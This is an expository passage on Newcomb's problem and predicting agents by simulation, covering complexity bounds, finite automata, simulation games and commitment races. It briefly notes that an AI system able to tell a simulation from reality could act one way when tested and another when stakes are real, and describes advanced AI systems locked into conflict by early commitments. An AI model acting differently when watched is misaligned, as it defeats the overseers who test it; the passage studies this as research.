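The target in Newcomb's problem is not contrapredictive unless it has some motive besides the money. It gains $1,000 by defying a forecast of one-boxing but loses $1,000 by defying a forecast of two-boxing. A target that wanted only money and somehow learned the forecast would therefore take both boxes in either case. This is true even of a target that follows evidential decision theory, because once it knows what is in the opaque box, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents.

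A predictor that had to publish its forecast could be right every time about targets that care only about money by always forecasting that they will take both boxes, but then nobody would win the million. With these targets, secrecy matters less for the predictor's accuracy than for preserving their reason to take only one box.

Suppose that proving the predictor wrong is worth an extra s dollars to the target. Scriven's second condition requires the target's worst outcome with surprise to beat its best outcome without it. The worst outcome with surprise is s dollars and the best without it is $1,000,000, so s has to be more than a million. A target that knows the forecast doesn't need s to be that large. If the forecast is one-boxing, it will two-box even without the extra s dollars. If the forecast is two-boxing, it will one-box when s is more than $1,000.

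Defiance costs much more if the forecast stays secret and the target can't work it out. Aaronson's predictor fills the box with the same probability that the target one-boxes. Against it, a target that chooses by flipping a fair coin wins $500,500 on average and makes the forecast wrong half the time. If the target values proving the predictor wrong at s dollars, the coin flip is worth $500,500 plus half of s, which beats the certain $1,000,000 from one-boxing only if s is more than $999,000. A target that would pay $5,000 to prove the predictor wrong would defy any forecast it could see. With the box closed, it would take one box if it accepted the evidential calculation, and the predictor would be right.

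A target's extra motive to defy a prediction may come from pride or from a side bet with a bystander. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people often defy a forecast only under certain conditions, for instance when they learn that the predictor is using it to manipulate them. In poker or war the target needs no extra motive, because an opponent who foresees its move gains and the target loses.

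## Predicting by running the target, with more time or computing power

A target that wants only the money has no reason to defy its predictor, but the predictor may be unable to follow its reasoning. If the target is a computer program, the predictor can instead run it, or a sufficiently exact copy, on the inputs the target will receive and see what it chooses. The beginner with a copy of Deep Blue did this on a fast computer, but a slow one also works, given enough time.

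### Running a program without understanding it

Suppose a program that is brilliant at mathematics will take one box if it can prove a certain conjecture within a trillion steps of calculation, and both boxes if it can't. A predictor who knows no mathematics can forecast the choice as follows:

1. Obtain the program. If the target is an artificial neural network, this means the code that runs the network and its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted.
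2. Copy the program's state, which is everything it holds in memory at the time of the forecast.
3. Collect the inputs that the program will receive before it chooses, including the wording of the problem.
4. Obtain the random seed, if there is one. Programs usually make "random" choices by a fixed calculation that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same choices.
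5. Carry out the program's instructions one by one until it takes one box or both, and fill the opaque box or leave it empty accordingly.

Only the last step involves much calculation, and it is mechanical. The draft textbook *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) quotes Alan Turing's description of a human computer, a clerk who follows fixed rules from a book, has no authority to deviate from them, and has an unlimited supply of paper. If such a clerk carries out the instructions of the mathematical program, she may end up with a proof of the conjecture without knowing what it is about, but she will still know what to put in the box.

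The copy can be imperfect. If an error reverses the copy's choice in one run out of ten, regardless of what the target would choose, the forecast is right 90% of the time, which is more than accurate enough for Newcomb's problem.

With a human target, it may be impossible to obtain the program and its state. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) considers it an open scientific question whether any technology could scan a brain in enough detail to predict its behaviour without destroying it. The question is open because quantum mechanics forbids exact copying of an unknown physical state, and nobody knows whether details at that scale affect what people choose. He is confident that outsiders can predict the behaviour of an ordinary digital computer, apart from any random numbers it draws.

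### What a simulation costs

If the predictor has the same kind of computer as the target, the copy takes as many steps as the original. A different kind of computer has to translate as it goes. Arora and Barak describe a machine that writes in the letters of the alphabet and another that can write only 0s and 1s, plus a blank and a start mark. The second machine can encode each letter in five digits, and it needs at most 20 steps to imitate each step of the first.

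A universal machine, which can read the description of any other machine and imitate it, needs about C × T × log₂ T steps to simulate T steps, where C depends on the machine it is imitating. For a trillion steps, log₂ T is about 40. The logarithm arises because the universal machine has to keep moving its stored data so that the right symbols are under its reading head. Moving all the data each time could take about T² steps in total, but leaving gaps in the data makes most moves short. The machine then has to shift about 2^i symbols at most once in every 2^i steps, so the shifts of each size take about T steps in total, and there are about log₂ T sizes.

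No general method of predicting what programs will do takes much less computation than running them. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, under which computers given enough extra time can solve problems that no program can solve without it. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version in 1965, in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*. The lecture notes *lecture 5* give a later, sharper condition. If r and t are time limits that depend on the input length n, and r × log r grows more slowly than t, then some problem can be solved in about t steps but not in about r steps. For example, a computer can solve some problems in about n³ steps that it cannot solve in about n² steps.

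The proof uses a program D, which is limited to t steps and works much like Ismael's defiant box. When D receives the code of another program, it runs that program with that program's own code as input. If the answer is 0, D outputs 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. Suppose a faster program F always gave the same answers as D but needed only r steps. If both receive F's code, padded if necessary to make the input long enough, D has time to finish running F, because r × log r steps fit within t. D then gives the opposite answer to F, which contradicts the assumption that they always match. So no program can forecast every t-step program in only r steps.

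Some targets are still easy to predict quickly. If a program calculates for a year and then takes one box whatever the result, anyone who reads its last line can predict that choice. The theorem only means that a predictor can't count on finding such a shortcut.

Aaronson argues that the theorem doesn't stop one agent, Alice, from predicting another, Bob, even if prediction might take as much computing power as Bob uses to decide. Alice needs only "a bit more computational power than Bob has". He notes that a program that runs for n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that runs for n² steps. This describes what happens as n grows without limit. With the T log T method, the extra 0.0001 in the exponent covers the overhead only when n has more than 55,000 digits. At realistic sizes, Alice might need dozens of times as many steps as Bob if their machines differ, and about the same number if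 they don't.

Aaronson suggests that Alice could prove she predicted Bob's choice by sealing her forecast in an envelope before he chooses, or by publishing it encrypted and releasing the key afterwards.

### A slower machine with a head start

A predictor can make up for the extra steps by starting early. Suppose the target will think for an hour, and the predictor's computer is 100 times slower and needs two steps to imitate each of the target's. The simulation then takes 200 hours, or eight days and eight hours. A predictor who obtains the program, its state and its inputs nine days in advance has 16 hours to spare. The required head start is the target's thinking time, multiplied by how much slower the predictor's computer is and by the number of steps it needs for each simulated step.

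| Target thinks for | Predictor's computer | Steps per simulated step | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100 times slower | 2 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 hour | 100 times slower | 2 | 8 days 8 hours |
| 1 hour | 100 times slower | 40 | about 167 days |
| 1 hour | 10 times faster | 2 | 12 minutes |

The calculation assumes that the target's thinking time is fixed. If the target can think for as long as it likes, the predictor and the target are again in the race that Lewis and Richardson described.

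The predictor also has to know the inputs, or the possible inputs, when it starts. If the target will learn ten yes-or-no facts just before it chooses, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of inputs. The predictor can simulate the target's response to each set in advance and look up the right one when the facts arrive. This takes 1,024 times as much computing, but a predictor with 1,024 computers can finish in the same 200 hours. Extra computers help less when there is only one set of inputs and each step depends on the one before, because the predictor then needs a faster computer or more time.

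### A target that tosses its own coin

Leaving out the seed can make the forecast of a single choice unreliable, even if the rest of the copy is exact. Suppose a target multiplies its seed, a whole number from 0 to 99, by 21, adds 17, and keeps the last two digits. It takes one box if the result is below 80 and both boxes otherwise. Each seed gives a different result, so 80 of the 100 seeds lead to one-boxing, and a target with a randomly chosen seed takes one box with probability 0.8.

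With seed 7 the result is 64, and the target takes one box. With seed 8 it is 85, and the target takes both. A predictor who knows both the rule and the seed is always right. A predictor who knows only the rule can run the copy with a seed of its own. The copy then agrees with the target 68% of the time, because both take one box 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both take two 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But the copy takes one box 80% of the time whatever the target does, so the forecast has no predictive skill.

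| Forecast | Agrees with the target | Skill | Target's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with the same seed | 100% | 1 | $800,200 |
| Copy with its own seed | 68% | 0 | $800,200 |
| One-boxing every time | 80% | 0 | $1,000,200 |

The constant forecast is more accurate than the copy with its own seed, but it gives the target no reason to take one box. The copy does give it a reason, because the target's probability of one-boxing, p, is also the probability that the copy takes one box and the predictor fills the opaque box. The target's expected payoff in dollars is therefore 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p). This is the same payoff as with Aaronson's predictor, so the target again does best by setting p to 1. Unlike Aaronson's predictor, a predictor with the copy needs only one run and never has to work out p.

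Once its own coin has landed, the target may be tempted to ignore the result. The opaque box is full with probability 0.8 whichever way the coin fell, so both evidential and causal decision theory would now recommend taking the extra $1,000. But a target that reasons like this always takes both boxes, so the copy does too, and the opaque box is empty. The forecast doesn't depend on how the target's coin lands, but it depends heavily on how the target makes decisions.

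The same procedure has skill when the population of targets is mixed. Suppose half the targets take one box with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and the predictor runs one copy of each target with a fresh random seed. It then forecasts one-boxing for 82% of the targets that take one box and 18% of those that take both boxes, a skill of 0.64. A target that doesn't know which kind it is can treat its own choice as evidence about what is in the box.

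A predictor can run many copies of the target to estimate p, the probability that it takes only one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever p is above one half, a target with p = 0.51 always finds the box full and also collects the extra $1,000 almost half the time. Its expected payoff is $1,000,490, more than it would get by always taking one box. Nozick's rule prevents this because the predictor leaves the box empty for any target that chooses at random. A predictor can apply the rule by running copies with different random seeds to see if they disagree. If p = 0.8, ten copies would not all make the same choice 89% of the time.

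### Secret seeds

A predictor with extra computing power can sometimes find a seed it was not given. The generator above has only 100 possible seeds, and anyone who sees one of its results can calculate the next. For instance, if the result is 85, the next calculation is 21 × 85 + 17 = 1,802, which gives 2. A cryptographic generator also turns a short seed into a long series by a fixed calculation, but its designers intend that nobody without the seed can tell the series from real coin tosses in any practical amount of time.

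The seed is commonly 256 bits long, which allows about 10^77 possibilities. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. Even a predictor with a billion times the target's computing power would do no better than one that guessed according to p. This assumes that no quicker method exists, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved. The protection also fails if the predictor can read the seed from the target's memory, since running the target once with that seed gives its exact choice.

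A predictor with unlimited computing power could find the seed by checking every possible seed against the target's past choices. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) examines players of this kind, building on work by the game theorists Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada. In a repeated zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, such a player can exploit an opponent whose strategy contains too little real randomness for the number of rounds. In other repeated games, this is not always possible.

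A target that gets its randomness from a quantum device has no seed for a predictor to find. Aaronson explains that experiments on pairs of entangled particles leave little room for a hidden rule that determines the outcomes of quantum measurements, unless influences travel faster than light or distant parts of nature are coordinated in advance. The predictor can know the probability of each outcome, but not which one will occur.

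### Automata of unequal size

A predictor without a copy could also try to learn the target's pattern by playing against it. Game theorists have worked out how much larger than the target such a predictor has to be. Their model uses finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. Each state determines the machine's current move and which state follows each possible move by the opponent. In an example from Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991), a two-state machine plays "top" until its opponent plays "right", then plays "bottom" forever.

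In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The predictor wins $1 from the target if the coins match and loses $1 if they don't, so it tries to foresee the target's moves while the target tries to be unpredictable. The target uses a machine with k states, and the predictor uses one with m states. Each player chooses its machine, possibly at random, without seeing the other's, and the machines then play forever. The predictor's average winnings are $1 a round if it foresees every move and zero if it can foresee none.

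Suppose the target has k states and the predictor has m. Ben-Porath proved that the predictor's advantage from having more states shrinks to zero as both machines grow, if the logarithm of m grows more slowly than k. This covers every case in which m is a fixed power of k, such as k² or k^10.

The target defends itself by tossing a coin k times in advance and building a machine that repeats the results in a loop. A person with pencil and paper would soon notice the loop, but the predictor's machine can record what it has seen only in its states, and there are 2^k possible loops. At the start of each pass through the loop, the machine is in one of its m states. The chance that it would predict a random loop well from any one state is exponentially small in k. The chance that it would do so from at least one state is at most m times as large, which is still tiny unless m is exponentially large.

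At the other extreme, Ben-Porath showed that a machine with about e^(c × k × ln k) states, where c is a constant, can predict the target completely. It stores a reply to every possible machine with k states and uses the opening rounds to find out which one it is facing. Neyman later found that in matching pennies, a number of states growing slightly faster than 2^k is enough, for example 2.001^k.

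*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows how many states, *m*, a predictor needs to foresee a target with *k* states. If one player has *a* possible moves in each round and the other has *b*, the predictor can be sure of effectively foreseeing the target, whatever the payoffs, only if *m* is at least about min(*a*, *b*)^*k*. More exactly, (log *m*)/*k* must approach log min(*a*, *b*) or a larger value as *k* grows. The predictor therefore needs roughly 2^*k* states for matching pennies and 3^*k* for rock-paper-scissors.

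| Target's states | Predictor's states, matching pennies | Predictor's states, rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | about 59,000 |
| 50 | about 10^15 | about 7 × 10^23 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | about 5 × 10^47 |

These numbers give only a sense of scale, because the theorem describes what happens as k grows. The predictor's success also doesn't jump at the threshold. With 1.999^k states it already wins nearly every round of matching pennies, though the target still wins a small fixed share of them. Neyman and Spencer leave open how well a predictor does with far fewer states, and how many rounds it needs before it can outguess the target.

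The threshold is less demanding when measured in memory. A machine with 2^100 states needs only 100 bits to record which state it is in, about as much as thirteen letters of text. The target needs only seven bits to track its place in a loop of 100 moves, because the moves are part of its design. The predictor doesn't know the design, so it has to store the whole loop.

A predictor that knows the target's design needs far fewer states. Ben-Porath's proof begins by showing that for any machine with k states, there is another with k states that gives the best reply to it in every round. Against a target with 100 states, a predictor that has the program therefore needs only 100 states, while one that has to learn the pattern by playing needs about 10^30. Knowing the design matters even more in Newcomb's problem, which has only one round, so the predictor can't learn by playing.

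### When the predictor has to pay for the simulation

If simulation costs money, a predictor that could run the target may choose to trust it instead, and the target may take advantage of this. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses an example in which Alice considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the system cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, it takes the whole $150,000. Knowing this, Alice declines, and neither side gains anything.

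Bobble then shares enough of the source code for Alice to pay a programmer $7,000 to run the system in isolation and see what it will do. The system can't tell, or can't react to, whether it is being simulated. If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate. But if Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000, and Bobble would then be tempted to defect. The two sides can settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, only if both sometimes vary what they do:

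- Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice loses $100,000 when she trusts a defector, so simulating saves her an average of $7,000, exactly what it costs.
- Alice simulates five times out of six and trusts blindly the sixth time. By defecting, Bobble gets $150,000 with probability 1/6, or $25,000 on average, exactly what it gets by cooperating.

On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, compared with nothing if she walks away. Walking away also remains an equilibrium, because if Bobble is likely to defect, Alice has no reason to pay for a simulation that will probably show that she should leave.

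If simulation becomes cheaper, Bobble defects less often, only 1% of the time if a simulation costs $1,000. Alice still simulates five times in six, because that rate depends only on how much Bobble could gain by defecting. Above $20,000, simulation is too expensive for Alice to come out ahead, and the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

Kovařík and colleagues describe Newcomb's problem as a relative of the trust game, but Newcomb's predictor usually follows a fixed rule and doesn't weigh whether a simulation is worth running. A predictor that did might simulate only some of its targets and fill the box for the rest. All the one-boxers would then find the box full, and so would the two-boxers it hadn't simulated. Its skill would equal the proportion of targets it simulated. With the usual stakes, any proportion above one in a thousand would make one-boxing the better choice on the evidential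 calculation, so five in six would be far more than it needs.

Kovařík and colleagues study games where lack of trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both sides would do better if the simulated player could openly commit to an action in advance. In nearly all such games, simulation that uses few enough resources makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both sides than any equilibrium without it. In a zero-sum game, such as guessing a number that the other player has picked, simulation can help only the simulator. Simulation can also hurt both sides. Suppose two partners could run a profitable business, and one would keep her share in an account with a four-letter password. If the other could easily simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money, so she would refuse to go into business with him, leaving both worse off.

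Being able to simulate can even hurt the simulator. In one of the paper's games, the column player does better with the left column than the right, whatever the row player does. The row player knows this, so she plays the bottom row, and she gets 2 while he gets 1. If she is certain to simulate him, he can choose the right column instead, knowing that she will see this and reply with the top row, her best response. She then gets 1 and he gets 2.

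### Seeing the odds but not the action

The simulation in Bobble's case revealed the actual choice, including the result of any coin toss. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies simulators that can learn only the odds of each choice. In one example, a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A simulator that can reproduce the robot's random numbers wins every game, but one that learns only the odds gains no advantage.

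In a similar trust game, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. Each side gains $20,000 if the robot cooperates, and Bob keeps all of Alice's money if it defects. Alice can simulate the robot for $2,000, but she learns only the probability that it will cooperate. Bob has no reason to submit a robot that always cooperates, since Alice would also trust one that cooperates 99% of the time. He can lower the rate to just over 83.3%, her break-even point. At 83.5%, she expects to gain $200 by trusting the robot, which doesn't cover the cost of the simulation. So she doesn't simulate, and in the only equilibrium she walks away.

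Bob exploits Alice here just as the target with p = 0.51 exploited the predictor that filled the box whenever p was above one half. Aaronson's predictor avoids this by filling the box with probability p, so any reduction in p lowers the target's expected payoff. Alice can't do the same, because in the model she always makes the best choice for herself once she has seen the odds.

Learning the odds does help Alice if she can also trust the robot partially, for example by keeping the money somewhere safer at a higher tax rate. With partial trust, each side gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses only $25,000 if it defects. Bob now has to keep the cooperation rate above about 88%, because below that Alice would switch from full to partial trust and he would earn less. At that rate she expects to gain nearly $6,000 by trusting the robot, which is more than the simulation costs.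 In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits a robot that cooperates at about this rate and occasionally one that always defects, Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes gives partial trust without simulating, and both make a profit.

Learning only the odds of each action can even be better than learning the action itself when the simulated player needs privacy. A simulation that showed only that the business partner picks her password at random would not help a thief. But Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether this kind of simulation improves a game's outcome is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large game.

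Both papers assume that the simulator has the right program. The 2023 paper warns that the other party might hand over fake source code, or change the program after sharing it. The simulated agent must also be unable to tell the simulation from the real situation, and the paper predicts that this will become harder to ensure as AI systems grow more capable. A target that recognised the simulation could take one box there and both boxes when the money was real.

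## Targets that can simulate their predictor

A target with more computing power than its predictor may be able to simulate the predictor, see its forecast, and only then choose. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can still forecast such a target correctly, and the target can end up $999,000 poorer because of its extra computing power.

### Drescher's problem

The computer scientist Gary Drescher devised the case, which writers on decision theory call "agent simulates predictor". The predictor can't run the target. It knows in outline how the target makes decisions, and it knows that the target can and will run the predictor in full. The reasoning then goes as follows:

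1. Before choosing, the target runs the predictor's program and learns the forecast.
2. The target now treats the forecast as a fixed fact. Whichever action it considers, the forecast it has seen keeps a probability of 1.
3. With the contents of the opaque box settled, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so the target takes both.
4. The predictor can work through these three steps without running anything. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.
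5. The target's simulation correctly shows a forecast of two-boxing, and the target collects $1,000.

The predictor's argument is a few lines long, and it stays that length even if the target becomes a million times faster. The predictor forecasts two-boxing for targets that will simulate it. If it also meets targets that accept the evidential calculation and cannot simulate it, it can forecast one-boxing for them. To have predictive skill in this mixed population, it only needs to know which targets will simulate it.

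The story's outcome is consistent, because the predictor forecasts two-boxing and the target takes both boxes. Some readers have objected that the story contradicts itself, since the forecast depends on the target's choice while the target reasons as if it did not. But the target is right that it can't change a forecast it has already seen. Its mistake, if it makes one, is having a way of deciding that leads the predictor to leave the box empty. Drescher concluded that the target would do better with a decision theory that takes one box here, provided the predictor can deduce that it does.

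### A model with two proof systems

In 2011, Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on decision theory, turned the story into a formal model in which the predictor and the target are both programs that search for mathematical proofs. A later version compares two ways of equipping them.

A proof system is a list of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. The axioms of Peano arithmetic say that there is a zero, that every whole number has a successor, and that addition and multiplication work in the usual way. They also say that if zero has a property, and the successor of every number with that property has it too, then every number has it. ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is strong enough for almost all of ordinary mathematics. It proves everything about whole numbers that Peano arithmetic does, and also proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that whatever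 Peano arithmetic proves about numbers is true. Peano arithmetic can't even prove that ZFC is free of contradictions. If a program eventually stops, both systems can verify what it does by writing out its steps.

The target looks for a proof that one of its two actions leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof of $1,000,000, then of $1,000, then of $0. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof, and if every search fails, it takes both boxes. The predictor looks for a proof that the target will take one box or a proof that it will take both, and fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof of one-boxing.

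**The target trusts the predictor.** Suppose the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, however long, and the target searches proofs in ZFC up to some large maximum length. Because the target's search must end, Peano arithmetic can prove what the target does, and the predictor will find that proof. ZFC also proves that the predictor will never find a proof of something false. The target can therefore prove that the opaque box is full exactly when it takes one box. It finds no proof that any choice pays $1,001,000 but finds one that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box. The predictor proves this and fills the box.

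This search could go wrong if the target found a misleading proof. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a proof that the target will not take one box would also yield a proof that taking one box pays $1,001,000. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show that a search of this kind can misjudge the options of a program that always gives the same answer. A target reasoning about itself avoids this problem. If it found a proof that taking one box pays $1,001,000, it would immediately take one box, which would make that statement false. A sound system cannot prove false statements, so no such proof exists.

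Suppose the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a maximum length and the target searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The predictor's search must end, so the target can find the forecast by writing out the predictor's steps. The target would then take both boxes whatever the forecast. If the forecast were one-boxing, it would prove that taking both pays $1,001,000, and if the forecast were two-boxing, the best result it could prove is that taking both pays $1,000. This argument has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor finds it, forecasts two-boxing and leaves the $1,000,000 box empty.

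| | Target trusts the predictor | Target simulates the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor searches | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to a maximum length |
| Target searches | ZFC proofs up to a maximum length | All proofs in Peano arithmetic |
| Target can prove | That the forecast will match its choice | What the forecast is |
| Target takes | One box | Both boxes |
| Target receives | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

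The swap separates two kinds of strength. A longer search lets a program run its opponent, and stronger axioms let it prove that its opponent's conclusions are correct. A target with only the longer search can compute the forecast but cannot prove that the forecast would have matched a different choice. The forecast is right in both cases, and in the simulating case a predictor with a limited search predicts a target with an unlimited one.

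The predictor makes up for its shorter search with stronger assumptions. Abram Demski (2018), in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, points out that a stronger logic gives shorter proofs but may turn out to be inconsistent, which would make the predictor's forecasts worthless. One can also defend the target's choice to take both boxes, since Peano arithmetic gives it no grounds for trusting a predictor that reasons in ZFC. But the target still proves that one-boxing pays nothing and finds no proof that it pays a million, although a target that reliably took one box would have received the million if the predictor could prove that it would take one box.

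No real computer can search all proofs. Soares and Fallenstein note that their version of the target would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will eventually stop. They accept this because they are trying to define the best choice, not to write a practical program. The model therefore shows only that a weaker search can be enough in principle.

### The number game

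Soares and Fallenstein describe a simpler case that they also credit to Slepnev. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

One player is a human, and the other is an artificial agent that can fully simulate the human and follows updateless decision theory. Wei Dai proposed this theory in 2009. It evaluates whole policies, which are rules that assign an action to everything the agent might observe, and it counts the effects a policy would have through anyone who runs the agent's program or reasons about it.

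The human doesn't know exactly how the agent works but has heard that it is a very good predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, the only number that would earn it anything. She writes 9 and the agent writes 1, so she gets $9 and it gets $1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent.

In this game the human is the less intelligent predictor. She can't simulate the agent, so she predicts its move from one general fact she has heard about it. The agent can't do better by choosing a different policy, because her choice depends on that fact and not on a detailed study of its program. Whatever policy the agent considers, when it simulates her it finds that she still writes 9.

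The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the game to numbers from 0 to 3, where the interesting choices are 1 (modest) and 2 (greedy). A modest player always gets $1, while a greedy player gets $2 against a modest one and nothing against another greedy one. If the opponent foresees the player's choice with probability p and gives the best reply, a greedy player expects $2p. The greedy choice therefore earns more on average whenever p is above one half, so the opponent does not have to be a near-perfect predictor. In the original game, writing 9 earns at least $9p on average, which beats a certain $5 once p is above 5/9, or about 56%.

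Readers of that post compared the game with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. One wrote that if you play Chicken against God, "then God loses", because he foresees that his opponent won't swerve and has to swerve himself. Another observed that a rock resting on the accelerator defeats any intelligent driver. Unlike a rock, the human has something to lose, since she wants the money, and she gets it by being predictable. A third reader pointed out that the result would be the same if she showed her number and left the room. The economist Thomas Schelling is known for analysing such cases, in which a player gains by visibly giving up some options.

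The agent could try the same thing by turning itself into a program that always writes 9 or always writes 5. This works only if the human finds out. Otherwise she trusts the agent's old reputation and writes 9, the sum is too large, and both get nothing. Similarly, a better way of deciding earns Drescher's target the million only if the predictor can deduce what the target will do.

### What acting first gains and costs

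The human gains because the agent adapts to her number and she doesn't adapt to its. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that this gives agents a motive to commit as early as possible. He considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. Such agents make threats whenever threats are likely to work, and they give in to credible threats. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other then swerves.

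"First" here refers to the order in which an agent learns and chooses, not to clock time. Kokotajlo explains that each agent learns about the other along its own timeline and yields to any commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. The human could write her 9 an hour after the agent writes its 1 and still act first, because the agent worked out her number before it chose its own.

Demski calls the ordering logical time, an idea that Scott Garrabrant had already raised. Suppose a chess player imagines moving her bishop, sees that she would lose, and makes another move. She is logically later than the imagined game because her real move depends on it. An agent knows what lies in its logical past and can partly control what lies in its logical future. When Drescher's target runs the predictor, the forecast moves into the target's logical past, so the target can read it but no longer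 influence it. Two agents who try to predict each other are competing to be later, but in Chicken it can be better to be earlier. Demski introduced logical time as an informal aid to thinking and did not want anyone to formalise it.

A party that acts first on a forecast can exploit a target that adapts to its action. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has an AI system's source code and can predict its responses. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and releases the virus only if the system will pay. A system that follows causal decision theory would pay, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so the researcher releases the virus. The researcher would not release it against a system that would refuse to pay.

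The system could change its own program so that it refuses such demands. If the researcher copied the source code before the change, however, the change has no benefit according to causal decision theory, because nothing the system does now can affect the copy. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the copy will reason the same way as the original, so if the original would decide to change itself, the researcher can discover this from the old code. A target therefore can't protect itself by changing its mind later if the predictor can deduce that change from earlier information.

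An agent that commits early, before it knows what the other side has done, may make a commitment that conflicts with the other side's. If two players of the number game have each heard that the other is a powerful predictor, both may write 9, and neither is paid. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. Their formulas for fairness differ slightly, so when they meet many years later, they are locked into a war.

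The other drawback of committing early is that the agent has given the commitment little thought. Kokotajlo argues that even a highly capable system may make this mistake, because the pressure to commit is strongest before the system is wise enough to see the danger. He describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and he is not certain that the problem is a big one. The argument also applies to weak predictors. The human with her 9 wins only if the agent adapts, and she has no way of checking that it will.

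### Deciding on a policy before looking

A target can escape Drescher's trap by deciding what to do before it simulates the predictor. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) makes this precise with a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including claims about what other programs will do, and improves them as it runs. The target runs the inductor briefly and uses these early probabilities to choose a policy, which specifies how to use everything the target works out later.

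Suppose the target can run for a trillion steps and the predictor for a million, and the target fixes its policy after a thousand. The predictor can repeat those thousand steps and learn the policy. The target can simulate the predictor afterwards, but its policy already determines what it will do. When the target chooses its policy, it doesn't know the forecast, but it can see that policies that one-box tend to go with full boxes, so it picks one of those. The predictor foresees this and fills the box.

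The target's best policy depends on how the predictor acts on its forecast. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the target should take one box slightly more than 95% of the time, just as p = 0.51 was enough against a cut-off of one half. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence in one-boxing, the target should take one box every time, as it should against Aaronson's predictor.

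Demski also argues that a logical inductor with much less computing power than its target can learn to forecast the target's decisions accurately when they eventually settle into a reliable pattern. Some risk of error always remains, because only running the target would remove it.

The repair's weakness is that Demski offers no rule for choosing the early moment, which must come after the target's probabilities have become sensible but before the target can work out the forecast. He calls the method a "dirty trick" that gives no insight into the underlying problem. If the predictor is very simple, there may be no suitable moment, because the target might know the forecast before it has reasonable beliefs about anything else.

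Demski's "planting flowers" case has the same difficulty. A creator examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will plant flowers, which the agent would rather not do but prefers to never existing. If the agent fixes its policy before it can tell whether it exists, it chooses to plant flowers, and the creator runs it. But if the creator has built in the knowledge that it exists, the agent no longer has a reason to plant them when it chooses.

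*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why it is hard for an agent to fix its policy early. An agent that gains new observations but never gets better at reasoning can write down a table of what to do in each case and follow it. An agent whose reasoning also improves can't, because its earlier self doesn't know enough mathematics to list the cases. The earlier self has to choose a complicated program and hand over control to a later self it doesn't understand, which Garrabrant compares to a human directing a more powerful AI. The earlier self therefore faces a version of the predictor's problem, since it must get a more capable agent to act as it intended.

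A well-chosen early moment doesn't solve every problem. In Troll Bridge, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it only as an experiment. Demski sketches an argument, which he had not checked in detail, that wherever the early moment is set, an agent using his method eventually concludes that crossing is unwise and from then on crosses only as an experiment.

The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) offers a simpler rule, under which an artificial superintelligence (ASI) doesn't simulate the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that the proposed method may keep a slight overlap between two sides' commitments from leading to disaster. Refusing to simulate the other side is safer against Newcomb's predictor, which follows a known rule and makes no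 demands of its own, than against a rival who may also have committed.

### Nesov's diagonal step

In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Vladimir Nesov (2012) tries to delay when one program can determine what another will do. Before deciding, a program searches up to some limit for a proof of its own decision, and does the opposite if it finds one. If the proof system is sound, no such proof exists within the limit, because the program would find it and make the proven statement false. The program uses defiance to keep its decision open, whereas a contrapredictive target values defiance for its own sake.

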